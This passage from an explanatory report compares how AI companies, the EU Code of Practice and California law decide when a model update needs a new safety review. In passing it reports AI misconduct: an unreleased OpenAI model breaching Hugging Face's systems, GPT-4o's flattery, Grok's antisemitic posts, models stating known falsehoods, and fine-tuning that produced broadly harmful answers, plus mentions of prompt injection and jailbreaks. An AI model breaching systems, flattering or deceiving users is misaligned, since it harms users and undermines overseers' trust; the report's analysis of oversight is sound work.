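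OpenAI also describes something close to a comparison of versions, which it calls lighter-touch evaluations. These are quick tests of whether a model needs more safeguards or a new report. They are optional, because OpenAI says only that it "may from time to time" run them at suitable trigger points, which "may include" the release of an updated model. OpenAI could therefore release every update for a year without running one and still comply with that paragraph of its policy. It probably does far more testing than that, but the paragraph doesn't commit it to any.

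In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, after one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds, and that the document mostly dated from 2023. OpenAI kept using the existing thresholds in the meantime, and on 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

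One of the rules OpenAI introduced that summer uses a named model as its baseline. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), expanded monitoring is compulsory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model "of Sol capability or higher". OpenAI already has Sol, so staff can compare a new model with it directly. The rule takes effect during training, long before any release decision.

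### Google DeepMind, Amazon and the rules side by side

Google DeepMind's policy has developed in much the same way as Anthropic's. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, the company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. By the September 2025 version, the trigger was qualitative, with the company carrying out a further risk assessment if a later version of a released frontier model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. Under its February 2025 Frontier Model Safety Framework, Amazon re-evaluates deployed models before any major update that could meaningfully enhance their capabilities.

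| Policy | Trigger | Baseline | Who decides | Must a comparison with the predecessor come before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public models | Model is "significantly more capable" | All models whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed | Anthropic, with its Responsible Scaling Officer interpreting the rule | No, though the trigger needs some comparison with earlier models |
| Anthropic, internal models | Risks "significantly exceed" earlier ones | The same | The same | No; publication within 30 days of the finding |
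| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | New frontier model, unexpectedly large gain, or significant change in deployment | Capability thresholds and existing safety reports | OpenAI's leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | No; tests against thresholds |
| OpenAI, Model Report | Basis for accepting the risk "materially undermined" | The existing report | OpenAI | No |
| OpenAI, lighter-touch evaluations | May include the release of an updated model | None given | OpenAI | No; the tests are optional |
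| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | Earlier version of the model | Internal governance bodies | No; tests against thresholds |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Major update that could meaningfully enhance capabilities | The deployed model | Senior leadership | No, but new evaluations must come first |

None of these policies requires a comparative audit. Under them, companies compare a new model with earlier ones to decide whether it needs a review, then mostly test it against fixed danger thresholds. Amazon's rule comes closest to a release gate for updates because it applies before release and depends on what the update could do, so engineers can apply it to a plan before there are any test results.

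### Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4.1

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025, 75 days after Opus 4. Under version 2.2 of its policy, then in force, Anthropic concluded that the new model met neither condition of the "notably more capable" test, because it was less than four times ahead of Opus 4 in effective compute and less than six months of post-training had accumulated. The policy therefore did not require a comprehensive assessment. Anthropic tested the model anyway, kept the safeguards it had used for Opus 4, and published the results as an addendum to the Opus 4 system card.

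Opus 4.1 was a modest improvement on Opus 4, scoring 74.5% on a standard coding benchmark compared with 72.5%, and Anthropic chose to give it a smaller review. A proportionate rule ought to work roughly this way, but the actual rule had no intermediate level between requiring a comprehensive assessment and requiring nothing.

OpenAI's decision on GPT-4.1 was more contentious. It released the model to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card, and a spokesperson told TechCrunch that OpenAI would not publish one because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". The day after the release, OpenAI published its revised Preparedness Framework. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI deploys externally, so when OpenAI decides that a model is not at the frontier, it also decides that this part of the framework doesn't apply.

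GPT-4.1 was a large step up from GPT-4o, the model many of its users had before, scoring 54.6% against 33.2% on the same coding benchmark. In May, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, argued that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with the model and did not surpass OpenAI's o3 in intelligence, so the safety considerations differed from those for a frontier model. That is a reasonable argument about catastrophic risk, because a model that can do less than o3 is unlikely to create a danger that o3 does not. But it doesn't help a customer who is replacing GPT-4o and wants to know what will get worse. The comparison with o3 is also a little awkward because o3 came out two days after GPT-4.1.

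Anthropic and OpenAI both classified their models by capability, but they used different baselines. Anthropic compared Opus 4.1 with its immediate predecessor, which was also the last model to have had a full assessment. OpenAI compared GPT-4.1 with its strongest model at the time. When a company sells several lines of models at once, the same update can need review under one baseline but not the other.

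### Three releases in 2026

The same thing happened with Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released on 24 July 2026 as an upgrade to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes it as "substantially stronger than Claude Opus 4.8 across the board" but "not more capable overall" than Fable 5, the company's most capable model on general release, which it had already analysed.

The card contains both kinds of comparison. Anthropic found that Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline answers about elections than Opus 4.8 and was better at resisting prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. Opus 5 also made false statements slightly more often, even though it was more accurate overall. Both can happen when a model answers more questions instead of saying it doesn't know. A trigger based on Fable 5 would not have required anyone to look for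 the increase in false statements.

By contrast, Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, meets a capability trigger for review. In its risk report, Anthropic called the model "significantly more capable" than any prior model and noted that people used it with more autonomy. Anthropic also considered it the best-aligned model it had released. The trigger still rightly calls for a review, because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves.

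The point release of 1 September 2026 is harder to classify. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, stricter for the public and looser for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the model "advances the frontier" in coding, knowledge work and problem-solving. The gains were smaller in the fields that matter for the policy. In chemistry and biology, Anthropic found only a modest improvement over Mythos 5 and Opus 5, and biology experts who had tested both Mythos models rated the new one equal to or lower than the old one. It is debatable whether the new model is "significantly more capable", since the policy has no guidance on how to weigh a large gain in coding against a small one in biology.

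This made little difference in practice, because Anthropic publishes a system card with every model release and uses it to explain how the new model affects the latest Risk Report. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not increased risk, but it also reported several regressions. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour, though better than Mythos 5. It gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It was also more likely to state something it knew to be false when a system prompt instructed it to and the harm seemed low.

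This is a much fuller account than the policy requires, and it includes regressions that an outsider would have had trouble finding. It also shows that whether something counts as a regression can depend on the choice of predecessor, since the new model behaved better than Mythos 5 but slightly worse than Opus 5.

### The circularity problem

A company can't know that an update has made a model significantly more capable until it has compared the updated model with something. The trigger is meant to help the company decide whether to do the expensive testing, but applying it already takes some testing. This difficulty is especially clear in the Preparedness Framework, because nobody can tell that an incremental update has brought an *unexpectedly* large gain without measuring the gain.

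The preliminary judgement can take a lot of work, as it did for Opus 5. Anthropic used results on coding, cyber attacks, biology and automated research to conclude that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than its strongest models. On the automated chemistry and biology tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic relied on additional evidence to decide that Mythos 5 was still stronger in this field. The overall conclusion matters because, for models that do not advance the frontier, Anthropic may skip its most laborious studies, such as uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task.

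Small technical choices can change which model appears better. When Anthropic updated the software for a virology test that includes images, the order of two models reversed. Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56 with the old software, but Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59 with the new software. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, and it is probably right, but a review trigger based on this test alone would have produced a different result after the update.

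Safety training can also hide a gain in capability. A new version that refuses more biology questions than its predecessor may score lower even if it could answer more of them correctly. Anthropic took several of its biology scores for Mythos 5.1 from an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot without harmlessness safeguards, because refusals would have lowered the results. A quick comparison of the two public versions might have missed a gain that a jailbreak could expose.

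Companies have found three ways to reduce the circularity, and each has a drawback. The old triggers relied on facts a developer knows before testing, such as computation and elapsed time. These triggers are easy to apply and hard to dispute, but they are only loosely related to what changed in the model. A rule based on computation might well have exempted DeepSeek's V4-Flash upgrade of July 2026 from review, even though it made large gains from post-training alone.

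OpenAI's lighter-touch evaluations are another way to avoid fully assessing every update. OpenAI runs a quick test on the update and does the full assessment only if the quick test finds something. For example, a company might make 200 updates in a year, 10 of them material. If its quick test catches 8 of those 10 and wrongly flags 19 of the other 190, the company does 27 full assessments instead of 200 and misses two material updates, which seems like a good trade-off.

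The company doesn't know it has missed two, because updates that pass the quick test never get the full assessment that would reveal the mistakes. It could check by fully assessing a random sample of the 173 that passed, but a sample of 20 would have a 78% chance of including neither of the two. A company would need a large sample or several years of data to learn how reliable its quick test was. OpenAI acknowledges a related weakness in its own methods by treating a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better prompting or tools may bring out more. A quick test that shows no change is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed.

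The remaining option is to assume that the model is dangerous and apply the safeguards anyway. Anthropic finds it difficult to establish whether its models can significantly help someone with basic training to make a known biological weapon, so it treats recent ones as if they can. Once the protections are in place, it spends less effort settling the question. OpenAI has likewise treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. This avoids a precise comparison and is probably the most sensible approach for severe risks, but it works only for dangers the company has already identified and knows how to guard against. The safeguards also have to keep working after the update. If an update makes a safety filter easier to get round, treating the model as dangerous gives no protection unless someone also tests the filter.

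### Changes of character

Probably none of these rules would have required a review of the best-known bad update, the April 2025 version of GPT-4o. It flattered people, but it was not notably better at biology, hacking or AI research, which are the three main capability categories in OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, according to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. It also would not have been "significantly more capable" under Anthropic's current rule, or had the meaningful new capabilities that Google DeepMind looks for.

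OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework comes a little closer to covering sycophancy, because it includes harmful manipulation. But OpenAI defines this as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, and its examples are influence operations and election interference. A chatbot that praises a user's reckless plan is a different problem. Even for manipulation, OpenAI has not settled on any risk tiers, and it thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The framework's definition of systemic risk also refers to severe harm, such as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Sycophancy could do a lot of harm in total without causing any single incident of that size.

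These limits make sense because a policy on catastrophic risk that also covered tone, flattery and reliability would trigger reviews constantly, and staff might start to treat them as a formality. Anthropic says it wants to keep its policy focused on catastrophic risks and handles other concerns through its usage policy and other research. OpenAI likewise keeps its capability thresholds separate from its promise, made after the GPT-4o rollback, to let behaviour problems block a launch.

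As a result, the written triggers are most demanding for rare, extreme dangers and barely cover the changes users are most likely to notice. Companies often test for those changes anyway, as Anthropic did with honesty in Mythos 5.1. But a company that skips such a test, or runs it and releases the update regardless, usually hasn't broken any rule in its frontier safety policy.

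## How laws and official codes define a significant update

Each company interprets the promises in its own frontier safety policy, but official rules also cover updates. The strictest is in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the model's earlier risk assessment, the developer must finish a new assessment before releasing the change. California requires a public report on a "substantially modified" frontier model but does not define the phrase.

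The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning roughly the most advanced models. The Act describes these duties in general terms. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and companies can choose to sign, explains in detail how to meet them. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and DeepSeek are not on the list. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

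### When the EU Code requires a new assessment

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has two levels of checking. Under Measure 1.2, signatories carry out lighter-touch evaluations throughout a model's life. These are often automated and don't have to meet the Code's standards for rigorous testing. Each signatory chooses its own "appropriate trigger points" for these evaluations and must describe and justify them in its safety framework. The triggers can depend on time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the computing power used for each answer, or affordances (what the model can do with the tools and permissions it has). For example, a company might test every month or whenever it connects the model to a new tool.

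The second level is a full assessment. The company identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the risks again. It must do this before first putting a model on the EU market, and it records the result in a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

Measure 7.6 determines when the company has to go through this process again. The test is whether it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its justification for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

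- One of the conditions that the company itself listed, when it gave its reasons for going ahead, has come about.
- The model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances" have changed materially or will do so, for instance through post-training, new tools or more computing for each answer.
- People are using the model in materially different ways, or developers are building it into different systems.
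- The model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- New developments suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate, for example because testing methods have greatly improved.

The second ground is broader than most of the company triggers because it includes propensities, the model's tendencies to behave in certain ways. An update that made a model more deceptive but no more capable could therefore require a new assessment. The ground also covers changes that don't alter the weights, such as giving the model access to a new tool.

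For most of these grounds, the company has a "reasonable amount of time" to update its report. For a deliberate change that the company releases on the market, however, the new report and the full assessment behind it must "be completed before the change is made available". The AI Office does not have to approve the change. The company sends the updated report within five business days of confirming it internally. The AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days if it considers the company to be acting in good faith and receives an interim report.

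Whether an update needs a full assessment depends on the company's own judgement of whether its justification still holds. For example, Anthropic's new biology filter of August 2026 let Fable 5 answer many more questions. A company whose report relied on such a filter would have to judge whether the new one still stopped the dangerous requests. If it did, the justification would stand and the company could release the filter without a full assessment; otherwise it would need one first. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk, so a full assessment may delay an update by about a month. The company can reuse any parts of the old assessment that are still valid, but it has a strong incentive to decide that nothing material has changed. The AI Office can check this decision to some extent by asking for records of the company's key decisions.

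A company must also send the AI Office an updated report, based on a full assessment, at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. It can skip this if the model has not changed, if a more capable model is due for release in less than a month, or if the model passes the "similarly safe or safer" test. The deadline helps cover a series of small updates, none of which would justify an assessment by itself.

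These rules probably would not have stopped the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Further post-training had changed the model's propensities, which fits the second ground quite well, and the Code lists public mental health among the risks companies should consider. However, the assessment covers only systemic risks, which the Act defines as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can also flatter people. A regulator could argue that flattery becomes more dangerous when a capable model does it for 500 million users, but OpenAI could reasonably have disagreed.

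### The "similarly safe or safer" test

The Code's closest equivalent to a comparative audit is Appendix 2.2. It lets a company skip some of the usual work if its new model is no riskier than a "safe reference model". The glossary defines "model" in such comparisons as a single version, so the reference can be an earlier version of the same product.

Not every earlier version qualifies as a reference. It must meet three conditions under Appendix 2.1:

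1. It was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has been through a full assessment that found its risks acceptable and the AI Office has its report.
2. The company has "sufficient visibility" into how it is built, what it can do and how it is protected. The Code assumes this for a company's own models.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

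The company then applies the test separately to each systemic risk, such as cyber attacks or biological weapons. The updated model passes for that risk if it meets three more conditions:

1. After looking for risks, the company does not reasonably foresee "any materially different systemic risk scenario" compared with the reference.
2. On relevant lightweight benchmarks, its scores are "all lower than or equal to" those of the reference, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
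3. There are "no known differences" between the models, in areas such as architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances or safeguards, that could be expected to increase the risk materially. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has increased.

A company that relies on the test doesn't need independent outside evaluators for that risk. If the model passes for every risk the company has identified, the Code also exempts the company from the six-monthly report and from publishing a summary of the Model Report. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

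The second condition covers whether the model has got better at anything dangerous, whereas a comparative audit mainly covers what has got worse, which is what a customer would want to know. The condition makes sense for risks such as biological weapons, where a more capable model is more useful to an attacker. But an update that made the model worse at science and much easier to jailbreak would pass it. Only the third condition could stop such an update, and the word "known" weakens that condition, because a company that has not tested for a difference may not know about it.

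The second condition, as worded, also depends heavily on the margin of error. Suppose a company runs 20 benchmarks on an update that is exactly as capable as its reference. By luck alone, the update will probably score slightly higher on about half of them. If the results are independent and there are no ties, the chance that it scores higher on none is about one in a million. Without some margin, almost no unchanged model could pass. The Code gives no figure for this margin. It does require a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, including measurement error, so a company should be more cautious about claiming a pass when its tests are noisy. Even small changes in test software can affect the result. When Anthropic updated the software for its virology test, the order of Opus 5 and Mythos 5 reversed, which would also have reversed the result under a strict reading of this condition.

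Requiring a fully assessed reference helps prevent risk from building up over many small updates, but doesn't rule it out. If model B is slightly more capable than model A but passes the test, the Code allows its developer to complete B's assessment without outside evaluators. B can then arguably serve as the reference for model C, which may again be slightly more capable. A company could avoid this problem by always comparing with A, but the Code doesn't require that. Models released before July 2025 can also serve as references, even if they were never assessed under the Code.

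### When a changed model becomes a new model

In guidelines that accompany the Code, the European Commission (2025) treats a model as the same model from the start of its main training run until the end of its use. Any changes the original provider makes during that time are part of the same "lifecycle", regardless of the amount of extra training, the version number or the name. Under the guidelines, DeepSeek's V4-Flash upgrade of July 2026 would therefore not have created a new model, despite its large gains. GPT-4o probably also remained one model through OpenAI's major updates.

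This is a limited loophole, because the provider must still keep its technical documentation up to date and assess systemic risks continuously throughout the model's lifecycle. But it means that "new model" is not a useful trigger for reviewing a developer's own updates, so a company has to look at Measure 7.6 to find out whether an update needs a full assessment.

The guidelines set a different rule for businesses that fine-tune a model someone else made. In principle, such a business takes on a provider's legal duties if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's "indicative criterion" for such a change is that the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, points out that the final text explicitly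 limits this threshold to modifiers other than the original provider.

For example, if the original model took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, an outsider would have to use more than 2 × 10²⁵. Outsiders often can't know or estimate the original figure, in which case the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² if it does not.

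The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a large model on a given amount of data takes more computation than training a small one on the same data, so a fixed threshold would have been harsher on people who modify large models. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would reach a third at the time, and called the criterion "primarily forward-looking". A business whose modification reaches the threshold has to document only its own changes and new training data. If the original model has systemic risk, the business also has to notify the Commission and take on risk assessment duties. A business that fine-tunes a model through the developer's API may not count as an outside modifier. The Commission decides this case by case, and an important factor is who controls the weights.

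These guidelines explain how the Commission intends to enforce the Act. They are not legally binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### "Substantial modification" of high-risk systems

The AI Act also defines a "substantial modification", but the term applies to high-risk AI *systems*, not to general-purpose models. A system is a product built around a model, such as a tool for ranking job applicants or monitoring hospital patients. The provider of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements for its intended purpose. A later change is likely to be substantial if the provider did not anticipate it in that assessment and the change affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

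*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) is the most useful guide to how this might work in practice. It comes from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. In June 2026, CERRE reported that EU legislators had agreed to delay the high-risk rules until late 2027 or 2028, and that the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

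In one of CERRE's examples, the vendor of a recruitment system replaces the general-purpose model inside it with a newer version, which significantly changes the system's accuracy. Whether the change counts as substantial depends partly on whether the vendor anticipated it in the original assessment. A provider can therefore reduce its later work by defining the first assessment broadly. A developer's update can also create legal work for its customers. If the vendor uses an alias, a model name that the developer can point to a newer version, the developer could replace the model without the vendor doing anything.

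Another example involves four AI systems in a hospital. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and the third uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The maker of the first system retrains it, which improves its accuracy for elderly patients. The update is probably not a substantial modification, because the maker declared a plan for such changes in advance, as the US Food and Drug Administration allows for medical devices. But the risk scores now mean something slightly different, and the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm system. Comparing the first system with its predecessor would show only the improvement, so someone would have to test the systems together to find any regression in the alarms.

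CERRE concludes that this approach is hard to apply to general-purpose chatbots, which usually have no initial conformity assessment to serve as a baseline. They also have no single intended purpose. If staff in a human resources department use a chatbot to summarise CVs, it is unclear whether they have turned it into a high-risk system. The reference model in the EU Code partly makes up for the missing baseline, but only for systemic risks.

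### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a transparency report from any developer that launches a frontier model or deploys a "substantially modified version" of an earlier one. The developer must publish the report "before, or concurrently with" deployment, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). The report summarises risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. The law therefore requires disclosure but doesn't gate release. A company can publish the report and release the update at the same moment, and the report doesn't have to compare the new version with the old one.

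The statute's definitions, which Counsel Stack reproduces, do not include "substantially modified". They define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications". An update can therefore bring a model within the law. For example, if a developer used 9 × 10²⁵ operations for the original training and adds 2 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning, the total passes the threshold. For a model already above the threshold, the definitions provide no test of whether an update is a substantial modification. A developer could judge it by how much training it involved, how much more the model can do, or how much the risk has changed, and these measures could give different answers.

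Assembly Bill 2013, an older California law on training data, also applies to a "substantial modification" of a generative AI system, according to CalMatters' digest of the bill. The law does define the term, as an update that materially changes the system's functionality or performance, including through retraining or fine-tuning. A court might borrow this definition for SB 53 but would not have to. The definition would cover a large share of ordinary updates, since developers usually retrain a model to change how it performs. The Attorney General enforces SB 53, so a developer that uses a narrower definition risks a civil penalty.

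New York was still considering its own law, the RAISE Act, when California passed SB 53, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiations that brought it closer to California's law. But the two states have different enforcers, so a developer can't safely assume that both will distinguish minor from substantial changes in the same way.

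### Compute as a yardstick

Several of these rules depend on the amount of computation used in training.

| Operations | Rule | What follows above this level |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 × 10²² | EU guidelines, fallback for outside modifiers | The modifier probably becomes a provider |
| 10²³ | EU guidelines | A model that generates language, images or video is probably "general-purpose" |
| 3.3 × 10²⁴ | EU guidelines, fallback if the original has systemic risk | The modifier probably becomes a provider of a model with systemic risk |
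| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | The law presumes systemic risk |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | The model is a "frontier model" |

Compute appeals to regulators, as it did to companies in their early policies, because a developer can estimate it before there is a model to test. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do but considered it the most suitable option available in 2025.

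Figures from Anthropic make training compute look like a considerably worse proxy. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that many recent gains in capability came from better algorithms and not only from more compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN adds that the figures include post-training, and another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still exceed the threshold.

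If these figures are right, many recent Claude models are not frontier models under California law, and SB 53 doesn't require a transparency report when Anthropic substantially modifies one of them. Anthropic publishes system cards for its new models anyway, but another company in the same position might not. IT之家 reports that McCandlish argued that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold had also left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. The recommendation is somewhat more credible because, according to McCandlish, the change could affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, since Anthropic believes its training is more efficient than theirs.

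The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter had the opposite worry about the 10²⁵ threshold. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass it within a few years, although they had written the chapter for only 5 to 15 companies. Both objections can be correct. As more companies can afford large training runs, a fixed threshold catches models that are no longer among the most advanced, and as algorithms improve, it also misses some of the most advanced ones. Moving the threshold to reduce one problem makes the other worse.

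The EU partly solves this problem because its threshold only creates a presumption. A company that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that the model is not among the most capable, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. California's definition has no such flexibility. Soon after SB 53 passed, Orrick warned in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that the law's thresholds might not keep up with changes in training techniques.

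Compute is an even worse guide to how much an update has changed a model. Betley and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on 6,000 examples of insecure code, which was enough to make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). If each example had 1,000 tokens and the model saw it once, the training took about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, nearly 30,000 times less than the lowest fallback figure in the EU guidelines. A business that relied on that figure would not know that it needed to check the model, although the Commission would say that its criterion is only indicative and that a small modification can still count if it significantly changes the model's risk.

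Many other updates don't involve training the main model. xAI's change to Grok's instructions in July 2025 used no training compute, and neither did the length limit that made Claude Code worse.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies slow the development of frontier models by setting common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its main training run. Unlike compute, loss reflects improvements in the algorithms used for that run. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls it an excellent research tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Pretraining loss would be particularly unsuitable as a trigger for reviewing updates because it does not depend on reinforcement learning. A developer could repeat all of a model's post-training,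 as DeepSeek did with V4-Flash, without changing the measure.

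## Proposals to judge an update by what it changes

Several researchers would rather judge an update by its effects than by training compute or pretraining loss, which describe how the developer made the model. These effects include a new ability, a request the model no longer refuses, and answers that differ from the previous version's. The researchers hope to replace words like "material" and "substantial" with changes a tester can observe.

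### Sorting updates by kind

*Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, a paper from The Future Society, analysed 143 changelogs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, covering October 2023 to January 2025. It sorted the updates into eight archetypes and linked each one to the sources of systemic risk in the EU's AI Act and code of practice. It found that 61.1% of updates could increase systemic risk, through new features, greater capabilities or wider deployment, while only 4.8% focused on safety and security.

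The labels behind the 61.1% seem to depend on the kind of update, so adding web search counts as a possible increase in risk whether or not it caused harm. The researchers also define systemic risk broadly, including how many people and businesses depend on a model. But changelogs contain only what companies choose to announce, which rarely includes regressions, so the true share could be higher or lower. It is also unclear what the researchers counted, because neither reported percentage matches a whole number out of 143 (87 would be 60.8% and 88 would be 61.5%). They may have counted separate changes within each changelog.

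Test scores are firmer evidence that updates matter. On average, the updated models were 10.2% more accurate on graduate-level questions and 32.3% more accurate on mathematical reasoning than at their first release.

The Future Society bases its tiered review on the kind of update. A full risk assessment would be needed for updates that expand capabilities (longer outputs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet), add a feature (web search in Mistral's Le Chat) or reach a new platform (the Gemini app for iPhones). Updates to developer tools, like minor performance improvements, would get a simplified assessment or none. About safety enhancements, the researchers say only that policy should encourage them.

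A developer can apply these categories before testing, which avoids much of the circularity in the companies' own triggers. But the categories depend on what the developer meant to change. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 would probably have looked like a minor improvement, while putting an unchanged model in an iPhone app would have required a full assessment. Safety enhancements need checking too, since a stricter filter can block many harmless questions. The researchers recognise that the hard part is defining and measuring changes well enough that large jumps in capability don't go unreviewed.

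### Three triggers with different consequences

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, and the first two depend on measured behaviour. A capability trigger applies if an update moves benchmark scores past a set threshold, significantly changes how often the model refuses requests in a fixed safety test, or adds a dangerous ability. The developer then repeats the full evaluation that the AI Act requires for models with systemic risk.

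A drift trigger is for changes in behaviour that are not clearly gains or losses. The tester sends a large, fixed set of prompts to the model and compares "fingerprints" of the answers over time. One fingerprint uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, so a general change in the answers shifts the numbers. Another is how often the model follows a required format, which matters when other software reads its output. If the drift passes a threshold, the developer updates the model's documentation.

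A component trigger applies whenever the developer changes the software around the model, such as the system prompt, tools or tokenizer (which splits text into pieces for the model). It requires no testing. The developer logs the change and discloses it within a fixed period.

Abraham and Bucknall call their numerical thresholds illustrative and leave open which behaviours matter and how much drift is too much. They expect companies to resist the system because it would raise compliance costs, expose them to more audits and limit their freedom to update silently. They reply that aircraft, drug and medical device makers already work under similar rules, though they don't claim AI carries the same risks.

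Including refusals in the capability trigger improves on most company policies, because an update can make a model easier to misuse without making it more capable. The proposal deals less well with changes of character. The sycophantic GPT-4o might have met the drift trigger, but OpenAI would then have had to describe the change, without having to fix it. xAI would have had to log its July 2025 change to Grok's instructions, but possibly only after the 16 hours in which the bot was posting antisemitic replies. The proposal calls for evaluation and disclosure when an update meets a trigger, but it doesn't state that the release must wait.

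### Measuring the distance between two versions

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) address the narrower legal question of when a model has changed so much that it should count as a new one. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, which they wrote for the European Commission's research centre, they suggest two ways to measure the change directly.

The first proposal compares capability profiles, which are estimates of a model's ability in four cognitive domains. The distance between two versions is the sum of the differences between their levels in each domain, with gains and losses counted equally. If the old version has levels of 60, 70, 50 and 80 and the new one has 63, 70, 46 and 80, the distance is 3 + 0 + 4 + 0 = 7. Someone looking for regressions would also have to check the direction of each difference.

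The second compares individual answers to multiple-choice questions, using a measure called CAPA. Two accurate models will agree on most questions just because both are usually right, so CAPA subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose both versions get 90% of the questions right and each question has four options. If their answers were otherwise independent, they would both be right 81% of the time and choose the same wrong answer about 0.3% of the time, so the expected agreement is about 81.3%. CAPA is about 0.73 if they actually agree on 95% of questions and about 0.20 if they agree on 85%, even though their accuracy is the same in both cases. The full version of CAPA also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

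Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles for deciding what counts as a new model, because the profiles capture broad changes and depend less on the choice of benchmark. Comparing individual answers seems more useful for a release gate, since an update can correct some answers and make others wrong without changing the average score. Neither method would have helped much with GPT-4o's flattery, which appeared in open conversation and not in multiple-choice answers. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's propensities, and therefore its risks, can change while its capabilities stay the same, but they leave measuring propensities to future work.

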